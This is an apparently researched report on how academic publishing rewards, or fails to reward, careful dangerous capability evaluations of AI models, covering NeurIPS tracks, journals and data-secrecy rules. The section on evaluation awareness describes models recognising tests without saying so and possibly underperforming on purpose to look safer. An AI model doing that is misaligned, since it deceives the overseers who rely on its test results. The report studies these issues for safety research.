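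The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Excluding the 118 papers withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews raises the disagreement to 26.6%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

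Conference decisions seem to have stayed about this noisy. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from public ICLR scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. There was no robust trend, even though submissions grew 24-fold. This estimate is less certain than the NeurIPS results because Huang simulated the second committee, and the method somewhat overstated consistency when tested against the 2021 experiment.

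Neither experiment tested whether reviewers are biased against evaluations, but the results do suggest a rough limit on how much extra care can improve a paper's chances. In 2021, the two committees made 54 recommendations for oral or spotlight presentations, which the conference uses to distinguish its best papers. In 26 of those cases, the other committee rejected the paper. So even if a careful evaluation reliably earned such a recommendation from one committee, its chance of acceptance by another might be only about 50%. Each accepted paper would then take 2,000 hours, still twice as long as the quick benchmark.

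Some of the disagreement between reviewers may be healthy. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, was personal opinion. They argue that inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time. Unusual evaluations therefore have a better chance of being published when reviewers' opinions vary than when reviewers share a bias against them.

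Authors also overestimate their chances of acceptance. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median prediction was about 70%, nearly three times the true rate. A researcher who believed that would expect a careful evaluation to take about 1,400 hours per accepted paper instead of 4,000. This overconfidence probably leads people to start some ambitious projects they would otherwise avoid.

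### Second chances

Researchers often publish their work or post it online after a rejection. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them, about a third, published elsewhere. Another 253 were online without a publication venue. Researchers may have retitled or abandoned the rest. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

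In the example, resubmission lowers the hours per accepted paper for both kinds of work, and it narrows the gap between them if revising takes about as long for each. The table assumes 40 hours per revision. For a single resubmission, it uses the 14.9% chance of acceptance that Beygelzimer and colleagues found when a second committee considered a paper that the first had rejected.

| What the researcher does after a rejection | Quick benchmark | Careful evaluation | Ratio |
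|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the paper | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 4.0 |
| Resubmits once, with a 14.9% chance | 774 hours | 2,847 hours | 3.7 |
| Resubmits until accepted, with a 25% chance each time | 370 hours | 1,120 hours | 3.0 |

In the last row, persistence cuts almost 3,000 hours from the careful evaluation, which makes it much less daunting, but it still takes three times as many hours as the benchmark.

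Revising a dangerous capability evaluation may well take longer than revising a benchmark. AI companies will probably have released new models by the next deadline, and reviewers may want results for them. Repeating a study with human participants takes much more work than running a fixed set of questions on another model. If revision takes the same fraction of the original work for both, the ratio stays at four however often the researcher resubmits.

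### Do citations make up the difference?

Committees also look at citations, and a widely used benchmark can attract thousands. *Impact, Attention, Influence* (2023), a study of datasets for self-driving cars, notes that some of the people behind successful ones became professors. Academia therefore seems to give at least some credit for this kind of work, although the datasets may not be what got them the jobs.

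AI safety articles also do well, with an average of 28 citations in ETO's analysis, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. This gives academics a reason to work on safety, at least under ETO's very broad definition, but not to choose a careful safety evaluation over a quick one, since both would presumably benefit. Even if only careful work received the extra citations, it would earn 1.75 times the credit, not four times.

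A researcher can't count on making a popular benchmark, either. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among language datasets with first reported results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. An average dataset in the top group was therefore used about 3.5 times as often as an average one outside it. If credit followed use, a careful evaluation that always reached the top group would earn nearly as much credit for the work involved as a quick benchmark that never did. Citations also take years to arrive, and a student may need a job before then.

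Comparisons between types of paper are less encouraging. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that papers presenting datasets at a software engineering conference typically got fewer citations than the conference's other papers. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language model safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics and found no clear citation advantage for the benchmarks.

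Chu and colleagues also tried to run the benchmarks' code, and only 39% of the repositories worked without changes. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code had more citations, as did those with prominent authors, but standard measures of code quality made no difference. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, with other researchers rewarding the care they notice immediately and overlooking the rest. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination, so the result might not hold for dangerous capabilities.

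### What researchers say about their choices

Two interview studies suggest that people in AI recognise these pressures. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. All were building AI for uses where mistakes could hurt people or other living things, such as cancer detection and road safety. They described work on data as slow, hard to track and poorly rewarded, while work on models brought prestige, publications and jobs. 92% had seen a data problem cause further trouble later in a project. Sambasivan and colleagues describe the practitioners as deeply committed to the people they served, so good intentions evidently weren't enough to prevent these problems.

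Much of the work in a dangerous capability evaluation is data work in this sense. Recruiting virologists and checking their questions, for example, involves no new model or algorithm. But only nine of the 53 practitioners worked in academia. Most were at start-ups and large companies, where they faced deadlines and clients who didn't want to pay for good data. So moving evaluation out of universities wouldn't automatically make people value it properly.

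*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about academic publishing. It reports interviews with 26 researchers, mostly academics, conducted between March and August 2025, about projects that use AI to help disadvantaged communities. One said that other doctoral students could publish three papers a year while a student on such a project might do months of engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Another had disguised practical work as a methods paper by "trying to add unnecessary methodological improvements".

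One of the paper's authors had similarly added trivial hardness theorems (proofs that a problem is hard to compute) to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers. The demand for novelty didn't stop these projects, but it took up time that could have gone into making the systems more useful. An evaluation team could likewise be tempted to invent a new scoring method when the money would be better spent on a second round of expert checking.

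The sample is biased and could understate or overstate the pressure researchers face. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had already published this kind of work, often at workshops and tracks set up for it. This excluded researchers who gave up early, who might describe stronger pressure. People who felt no pressure may also have been less keen to be interviewed about obstacles.

### Evaluators who don't need the papers

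Many people who make dangerous capability evaluations work for organisations such as SecureBio, METR and the AI companies, and aren't trying to become professors. Academic rewards affect them only indirectly, for example if they want to hire someone from a university or return to one. This unplanned division of labour is roughly the one Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, with hard-to-measure work in separate jobs.

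The incentive could still matter if those organisations can't hire enough people, or if they depend on academics for specialist knowledge. A virologist might write a few questions for a fee, but might be less willing to lead a year-long project without the prospect of a publication. The example also counts only the hours of the researcher whose career is at stake. A grant that pays for experts and engineers could reduce that person's time on a careful evaluation to much less than 1,000 hours.

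The evidence from machine learning firmly establishes that conference decisions are noisy, and the interviews show that at least some researchers have changed their projects to look more novel. Extending these findings to dangerous capability evaluations is an inference, because neither interview study focused on people who build them and neither NeurIPS experiment reported separate results for papers on them. Cybench, the hacking benchmark from Stanford, shows that academics can succeed with this work.

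If the inference is right, academic rewards would increase the number of quick benchmarks but reduce the number of slow studies, and coverage would tilt towards subjects with ready-made public material, such as hacking. The conference evaluations in the previous section do lean towards such subjects, but secrecy and a shortage of biologists in machine learning could also explain this. Interviewing academics who considered making a biological evaluation and then dropped the idea could help to separate these explanations, especially if the interviewers asked what each person worked on instead.

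## Have dedicated tracks and journals changed what is rewarded?

In 2021 NeurIPS set up a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, because its organisers thought the conference gave researchers too little reason to write them. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported that fewer than five accepted papers a year proposed new datasets, and only about ten systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Good results on a few famous benchmarks helped a paper get accepted. Tests on unfamiliar real-world data were harder to publish, so the field valued them less.

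Vanschoren and Yeung partly blame reviewing rules that suited algorithms. Datasets are hard to review anonymously because the websites that host them often reveal who made them. Reviewers also need to check how the makers collected the data and whether it will stay available, which they don't need to do for algorithms. The new track had its own criteria and let reviewers see the authors' names. In its first year, it had two deadlines, in June and August, so that authors could submit almost continuously.

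### More papers, and proper credit for them

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, reported 484 submissions and 174 acceptances in the track's first year, more than ten times the earlier number of such papers at NeurIPS. Some would otherwise have appeared at other conferences or in data journals, so the total supply of datasets grew by less than the supply at NeurIPS. Submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

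Researchers also get better credit for papers in the track. The 2021 papers were published in separate proceedings, but later ones are in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, so a committee that counts NeurIPS papers has no obvious reason to leave them out. One of the four best papers of 2025 came from the track, according to NeurIPS's conference fact sheet (2025).

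The datasets track became harder to get into, accepting 36% of submissions in 2021 but 25.3% in 2024, when the main track accepted 25.8%. The chairs had aligned the track's standards with the main track's to protect its reputation. Their account of 2025 gives no acceptance rate, but they were aiming for even closer alignment. At the main track's 2025 rate of 24.5%, the datasets track would have accepted about 490 papers.

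In the earlier made-up example, a careful evaluation takes 1,000 hours. That comes to about 2,800 hours per accepted paper at a 36% acceptance rate, and about 3,950 at 25.3%. Someone planning an evaluation would spend fewer hours per accepted paper on a track with a higher acceptance rate, but hiring committees might eventually notice the higher rate and discount the track's papers.

Neither rate changes the choice between a careful evaluation and a quick one. Both go to the same track, and if reviewers can't tell them apart, both are equally likely to be accepted. The track therefore encourages people to build evaluations instead of algorithms, but not necessarily to build them carefully.

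Growth in the track has also slowed. Its submissions rose by 10% in 2025, while main-track submissions rose by 38%. The chairs took this as a sign that the track was stabilising. Another possible explanation is that researchers now feel comfortable sending benchmarks to the main track, since the chairs say that benchmarks and evaluations are the papers that most often could fit either track.

The best-known dangerous capability evaluations fit that second explanation. None of the six peer-reviewed examples in the earlier table of ten appeared in the datasets track. Six papers are a small sample, but these evidently could be published without a special track.

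### What the track accepted in 2025

According to NeurIPS statistics, 84% of papers accepted to the 2025 track introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. The 2021 figure was about 80%, including papers that combined a dataset with a benchmark, so the share had hardly changed in four years.

A high share of new datasets isn't bad in itself, since the Virology Capabilities Test would have counted as one. But much of the work that makes a dangerous capability evaluation trustworthy produces no new dataset, such as trying harder to elicit a model's abilities or getting more experts to check an old answer key. Although Vanschoren and Yeung had invited audits of existing datasets from the start, such work made up at most the remaining 16% of papers in 2025.

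The 84% figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show that reviewers prefer new datasets. If 84% of submissions also introduced new datasets, reviewers had no preference, and the imbalance came from what authors chose to write. Acceptance rates for each type of paper would show whether reviewers had a preference, and the chairs presumably have the data to calculate them.

In the survey, 58% of authors agreed that the stricter rules on hosting and describing data, which the conference had introduced that year, made reviews fairer or more thorough. Another 25% said that review quality needed to improve. Their complaints included reviewers who ignored authors' replies, AI-generated feedback, and an emphasis on new methods over real-world impact. The track was supposed to fix the last of these problems. It is unclear how many of the 25% raised it, though, and anyone whose paper has just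 been rejected has a motive to find fault with the reviewers. The survey therefore shows that the demand for novelty had survived inside the track, but not how common it was.

The reviewers' survey answers are more worrying for dangerous capability evaluations. Eleven per cent of respondents had judged papers without looking at the datasets directly. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and the less diligent ones were probably less likely to do so, so the true figure could well be higher.

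Many of the reviewers who did look may not have known enough to judge. The chairs reported gaps in reviewers' knowledge of specialised fields, including medicine and AI for science, and said that each paper needed experts in both the subject and data. A virology benchmark would therefore need virologists among its reviewers. NeurIPS can ask them, but reviewing for a machine learning conference gains them little in their own field.

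Scores didn't separate the papers well either. The chairs explained that a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way a proof can be, so scores were higher and closer together than in the main track. They also found merit hard to compare, since a dataset that fills a serious gap in a small field may be worth as much as one on a popular problem. So they had senior area chairs rank the papers and write a detailed case for any that scored below the track's average of 4.25. This might rescue an unusual evaluation that reviewers didn't appreciate, if a senior area chair understood why it mattered.

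Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, described the new requirement for a standard machine-readable file with information about each dataset, which lets software reliably check that links work and that a licence exists. Of the reviewers surveyed, 69% found the resulting reports useful. Many safety benchmarks would benefit from such checks. But the checks cover parts of quality that were already easy to verify, so authors might reasonably spend the last week before submission on the licence instead of the answer key.

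### The 2026 rules

For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and made evaluation a subject of research in its own right. A paper can now study how a benchmark fails, compare two ways of running it, audit someone else's results or report a negative finding. It doesn't need to introduce a new model or do better than earlier work. The track's definition of evaluation also covers user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), so uplift studies could qualify.

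These rules suit some of the most useful work on dangerous capabilities. The Naptime project, for example, got much higher scores from GPT-4 Turbo on an existing hacking benchmark. Someone who did this today could present it as a stress test of an earlier evaluation, without inventing a new benchmark.

Inconclusive studies would still be hard to publish. NeurIPS says in its FAQ for authors that negative results are welcome if they bring new insights and the experiments demonstrate them thoroughly. Reflection AI's trial with 20 novices would probably not be thorough enough. Rejecting it would be defensible, because a small trial that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. But a researcher who can afford only a small trial runs a greater risk of rejection than one who builds a question set.

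The instructions to reviewers also changed. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines, a paper can be original because it exposes a failure or offers a new insight into an existing method. A new dataset doesn't qualify on its own. Authors must also explain what claims it supports, what those claims assume and where they stop being valid. The makers of a virology test, for example, would have to state whether a high score means that a model is dangerous or only that it is good at troubleshooting. Ho and Berg found this kind of ambiguity throughout companies' biology tests, so the requirement could improve even papers that would have been accepted anyway.

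Reviewers on the track may not use AI tools, even though the main track is running an experiment with them. According to the NeurIPS call for papers, reviewing is also now double-blind by default, with exceptions for datasets that authors can't anonymise. This could help a little-known academic who competes with METR or an AI company, but it also hides a team's record, which would give reviewers some evidence of how thorough its elicitation was. The track also requires authors to make nearly all new data public, which is a serious obstacle for biology evaluations.

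It is too early to say whether reviewers will follow the new guidelines, because NeurIPS presents the first papers accepted under them in December 2026. Liu and colleagues' model gives a reason for doubt, because in it a reform that changes only some reviewers' habits fades away. If the share of accepted papers that introduce new datasets doesn't fall well below 84%, the new name has probably changed how authors describe their work more than what they do.

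### A journal that asks whether the claims hold up

Authors who don't want to argue about novelty can submit to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an online journal that takes submissions all year. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They aren't supposed to reject a sound paper because it is unexciting.

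TMLR papers can also be presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal papers for presentation at its 2026 conference, and 64 of them came from TMLR. This gives authors some of the visibility of a conference paper without the conference deadlines, but 64 is very few compared with the thousands of papers in the main track.

In principle, TMLR's standard could favour careful work over quick work, which a dedicated track can't do. Suppose it accepted 90% of careful evaluations and only 25% of quick ones. If a careful evaluation again takes 1,000 hours and a quick one 250, each accepted paper would take an average of 1,111 hours of careful work or 1,000 hours of quick work, which makes the two almost even.

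Quick work can be sound if it claims little. "These five models got these scores on these 200 questions" is a well-supported claim even if the questions took a weekend to write. If TMLR accepted 90% of both kinds of paper, the quick one would take only 278 hours, and the careful evaluation would again take four times as long. Judging claims against evidence protects readers from exaggeration, but it doesn't reward researchers for collecting the evidence that a stronger claim would need.

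### Credit for repeating other people's work

Dangerous capability results need outside checks, and the machine learning community has an institution for them. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in getting researchers to repeat published work and share their findings. Some universities used it for teaching, and a University of Amsterdam course built its whole curriculum around it.

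The organisers recognised that reproduction studies do badly when reviewers look for novelty, so they kept adding rewards. They first published papers through *ReScience*, a specialist journal, and moved to TMLR in 2023. In 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, where a well-documented failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a confirmation.

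The reproducibility track at NeurIPS gives papers slightly less official status than it appears to. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), authors must first get their paper into TMLR, and it stays in TMLR's proceedings instead of NeurIPS's, so a committee that strictly counts NeurIPS papers would leave it out. The track is also small, and NeurIPS accepted only 16 papers to it for 2026.

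Its scope leaves out much of the testing that most needs checking. Submissions may examine papers that top machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. On a strict reading, five of the six peer-reviewed evaluations in the earlier table qualify, but none of the biology tests does. WMDP came out a year too early, and the Virology Capabilities Test was self-published. Results that appear only in a system card don't qualify either. The organisers also invite work on the reproducibility of AI systems in general, so they might make exceptions, but a cautious student would pick an ordinary conference paper.

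### The Alignment Journal

A new journal called *Alignment* tries to improve reviewing by paying for it. Its founders, who come from the AI alignment community, think that good reviews are scarce because reviewers get almost nothing for them. They plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and have suggested a starting formula, in dollars:

payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + 300 for writing the reviewer abstract

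Quality is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if delivered a week early. An excellent one would earn $1,500 if delivered two weeks early by a reviewer who also wrote the abstract.

Each accepted paper has a reviewer abstract, a short public guide written by a reviewer and printed alongside the authors' summary. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who should read the paper. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper.

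Reviewer abstracts could be very useful for dangerous capability evaluations. From an acceptance, a policymaker learns only that a paper passed review. In an abstract, reviewers could add, for example, that the questions were excellent but the team spent only two days on elicitation, so the score is probably too low. People who never read the methods section, including hiring committees, could then see how careful the work was. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, careful work would become easier to measure, and so easier to reward.

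The founders tried both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for the abstract, or about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was little conflict. First reviews arrived promptly, though reviewers were slower to respond afterwards. The trial is weak evidence on whether paying reviewers improves reviews, because the payments hadn't yet gone out when the founders described it and the conference's own deadlines may explain the promptness.

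Payment works less well in this field because some government employees can't accept it. The founders give staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories as examples, and these are among the people best qualified to review a test for biological or cyber risks. The founders would let them direct the money to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

The larger problem is that most dangerous capability evaluations fall outside the journal's scope. It is starting with foundational research, such as theories of how agents behave, proofs of safety and the theory behind interpretability, along with experiments that inform these subjects. The founders also don't plan to take replications of experiments at first, and they consider reviewing plans before results a low priority for the work they want. They have good reason to start small, since a journal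 needs an editor who knows a subject to review it properly. The editorial board could widen the scope later, and the advisory board already includes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who works on dangerous capability evaluations.

In early 2026 the founders expected to open the journal to submissions in April at the earliest, and to publish each paper when it was ready. By December 2026 it would have been open for at most eight months, which is too short for hiring committees to know much about how a paper in it should count.

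### Time, upkeep and jobs

The rules of these venues leave different kinds of evaluation work with very different prospects:

| Work | NeurIPS evaluations track | TMLR | NeurIPS reproducibility track | *Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dangerous capability benchmark | In scope | In scope | Out of scope | Probably out of scope at first |
| Better elicitation on an existing benchmark | In scope | In scope | Only if the original is in a top venue since 2025 | Probably out of scope at first |
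| Uplift study | In scope | In scope | Only as a repeat of such a paper | Probably out of scope at first |
| Existing test run on a new model | Needs a new insight | Needs interested readers | Needs a new insight | Out of scope |

The last row describes much of what companies and governments use. When SecureBio tests a model before release, the test is valuable because it provides an answer about that model in time, not because it teaches something new about evaluation. A journal full of such results would be dull, and academic venues can't be expected to publish them all, so someone else has to pay for this work.

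Upkeep has a similar problem. Vanschoren and Yeung made authors responsible for maintaining their datasets, and NeurIPS now requires long-term hosting. Both rules add work without adding credit, because a paper counts once, however long its authors maintain the data. This may partly explain why most of the safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue had stale code. The 2026 rules help a little, since they invite papers that refine an existing evaluation. A substantial revision, like SecureBio's second version of its virology test, might now earn a second paper, but fixing 30 bad answers probably wouldn't.

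No venue shortens the research itself, either. *Alignment*'s founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, and they would spend about $3,000 on reviewing it. That would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost of a paper without funding the research, so an academic who needs 50 virologists for a year would still need a grant.

Hiring is the hardest reward to change from outside a department. NeurIPS has done about as much as a conference can for computer scientists by publishing evaluation papers in its main proceedings and considering them for its main prizes. But biology departments mostly judge people by articles in biology journals, so a NeurIPS paper in any track may count for little when a virologist applies for a job. The track has given machine learning researchers a reason to build evaluations, but many of the missing evaluations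 need biologists to lead them.

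## Can an evaluation be published if part of it must stay secret?

NeurIPS's evaluations track expects authors to make new data public, but people who test for dangerous capabilities often have good reasons not to. How long the material must stay secret and who can safely see it depend on the reason, so a rule that suits one kind of secret may be useless for another.

### Why testers keep things secret

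Some test material is itself hazardous. If a question asks for a step in making a weapon, the question and answer together form part of the instructions. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, advises in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should share such datasets only with vetted people who have a legitimate need for them. The datasets may have to stay secret for decades.

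Other questions are harmless, but publishing them would spoil the test. Once they are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would then be a poor measure of ability. Some authors put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but ISED warns that it is hard to keep any public text out. Any honest reviewer can safely see these questions, and the secrecy can end once the test is no longer used.

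Attack methods, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish until someone fixes the weakness. The tester can tell the developer first and publish later. This works less well for models with downloadable weights, because people can keep using the old version.

Companies also have their own secrets. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto METR's review of an internal Anthropic document or remove any part of the review. METR states that Anthropic removed nothing, and that METR made minor changes after feedback but kept its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed. The review concerned misalignment, but the same terms would create the same problem for a capability test.

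ISED's guidance lists the first three kinds of material, but not company secrets, as things to withhold. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can look out for bias.

### Does publishing a test help models recognise it?

A published paper may also teach future models what a test looks like. A model that recognises a dangerous capability test could deliberately do badly and look safer than it is. It could also cheat and look more capable than it is.

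Models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured the results by AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

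The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. On transcripts from the hacking benchmark Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the "test" answer about 60% of the time to one question and at least 95% to another. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted.

Evidence on what models do unprompted is patchier. cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Anthropic based these figures on signals inside the models as well as on what they wrote. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether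 the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Counting only what models write gives lower rates of test awareness, because models often recognise a test without mentioning it. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous robot tasks, the visible reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where models controlled the robot step by step and saw the results. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes older results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

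It isn't clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it behave better, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have made it both suspicious and careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

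None of these studies compares published tests with unpublished ones, so none shows that publication is the cause. Researchers could find out by building two tests in different styles, publishing one, and checking whether later models recognise it more easily. Until someone does, this is a weak reason to hide a test's design, especially since models can pick up on clues that don't depend on publication, such as questions worded like an exam.

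### What NeurIPS allows

For the 2026 NeurIPS evaluations track, authors had to submit their paper, data and code by May 6, with the data and code in final form. Reviewers had to be able to open everything without asking the lead researcher. Authors could keep a new dataset behind a private link during review, but NeurIPS requires them to make it public by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version of the paper is due. If they don't, the conference may remove the paper from the programme and the proceedings.

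There are two partial exceptions. One lets authors keep a held-out set private, for example to avoid contamination, as long as they describe it in the paper and the public part of the dataset is still the main contribution. NeurIPS sets no minimum percentage for the public part, so authors can't be sure how reviewers would treat a test that was half private.

Authors may also use gated access, which NeurIPS calls an exceptional measure. It must be necessary for the public good, and there must already be an established way of approving users that meets three conditions:

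- It is open to a large section of the public.
- It responds and gives access quickly.
- Its operators guarantee to maintain it for many years.

The NeurIPS exception for restricted data is modeled on PhysioNet, a medical data service that gives access to anyone who learns how to handle data about people and agrees to the rules. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if its authors use the exception to restrict data for reasons it doesn't cover.

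PhysioNet's approach makes sense for medical records, where a major risk is that an honest researcher will be careless, and a course can reduce that risk. But it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to make a weapon, because that person could take the course too. To keep such people out, access controls for hazardous biology have to turn away most of the public, which the first condition forbids.

On a plain reading, the rules would treat some of the evaluations described earlier as follows:

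| Evaluation | What its makers share | Likely result under the 2026 data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | All code and data | Passes |
| WMDP | All questions in the final benchmark | Passes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions, with approved groups only | Probably fails, because the gate is too narrow |
| SecureBio's three later biology benchmarks | Licences for AI companies | Fails |
| OpenAI's 21 unpublished biology results | A description | Fails, at least until the academics publish their results |
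| Better elicitation on a public benchmark | A method and new scores | Passes, since it introduces no new dataset |

The last row describes an important option for academics. Under NeurIPS's call for papers, authors must submit code if their main contribution is a reusable tool or benchmark. An empirical or methodological paper may leave it out if the text gives reviewers enough detail to judge the claims. A project like Naptime, which improved elicitation on an existing hacking benchmark, could therefore publish its results and keep the riskiest code private.

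Researchers could also submit to the NeurIPS main track, where METR published its time-horizon study, because the data-release rules apply only to the evaluations track. But authors are supposed to choose the track that matches their main contribution, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if it is irrelevant to its track. A new virology benchmark would be hard to present as anything other than an evaluation.

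### How WMDP got published

WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark accepted by ICML in 2024, shows how a team can publish a biology test by leaving out its most dangerous questions. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make. Academics and technical consultants wrote threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then divided knowledge into three levels of hazard, from general science at the bottom to instructions for weapons at the top.

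*The WMDP Benchmark* draws its questions from the middle level, which means they cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Its developers hoped that a model's score would track its knowledge of the worst material without the benchmark containing any.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. To screen for danger, the makers then:

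1. asked experts to flag sensitive questions, and removed those immediately;
2. had two more experts check every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information;
3. assessed the benchmark against American export controls, with help from outside lawyers.

The first version, from March 2024, had 4,157 questions. The version in ICML's proceedings had 3,668, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*.

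The makers had removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which they used as a private check. If the public questions were a good proxy for these, a model should do about equally well on both sets. They tested two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and found similar accuracy on the two sets both before and after unlearning, a procedure that tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. Unlearning reduced Zephyr's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on the private ones fell too.

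This is a clever use of questions that would otherwise have gone unused, and it does support the proxy, but it is a fairly imprecise check. At Zephyr's original accuracy, 122 questions give a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so a real difference of eight or nine points between the sets could easily go unnoticed. Results from two small models also can't show that the relationship holds for much stronger ones.

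### What the compromise cost

The clearest drawback is that WMDP doesn't directly measure the knowledge people worry about most. As with other biology benchmarks, a high score is ambiguous, because a model may get the individual facts right without being able to combine them into a plan. The omissions were also uneven. For example, its developers limited coverage of how someone might release a pandemic agent, the last step of the attack.

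Another problem emerged after publication. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options for the 1,273 biology questions but not the questions. All three picked the right answer to 405 of them, or 31.8%. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. A model that got those 405 right from clues in the options, and guessed on the rest, would score 49% without knowing any biology.

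Some of the clues to the right answer are also common in badly written exams. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that "All of the above" and similar options were correct most of the time.

Secrecy explains why WMDP asks about less dangerous knowledge, but a model can answer some questions without even that knowledge because they are multiple choice. WMDP uses this format so that a computer can mark the answers and other researchers can easily reuse the test. A completely private test in the same format could have the same problem.

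### The case for openness

The WMDP flaws are also a good argument for publishing. Outsiders found them because they could read the questions. *Deep Ignorance* then offered a cleaned-up set of 868 questions, which gave the public a better test. If the questions had stayed inside one company, someone there might have noticed the same problem, but outsiders could not have known to discount the scores.

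Public tests also let people work on solutions. With WMDP, for example, researchers can compare methods of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, including the one WMDP's makers developed.

Openness also makes replication easier, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will try. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie coded them alone. Even so, the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing any of these checks is only about 28%.

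Finally, people may not trust a result they can't check, particularly if it comes from the company selling the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of an international network of government AI institutes agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but had not settled what evaluators should withhold. Governments couldn't resolve this even with access to classified advice, so it isn't surprising that conference organisers have fallen back on a simple rule.

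### What a held-out set buys

A held-out set is the one form of secrecy that the NeurIPS rules clearly permit, so it is worth knowing how much it can do. Suppose a team writes 250 questions, picks 50 at random to keep private and publishes the other 200. A year later, a new model gets 80% of the public questions right and 64% of the private ones. The gap is 16 percentage points, which looks like contamination. To see whether it could be luck, the team calculates:

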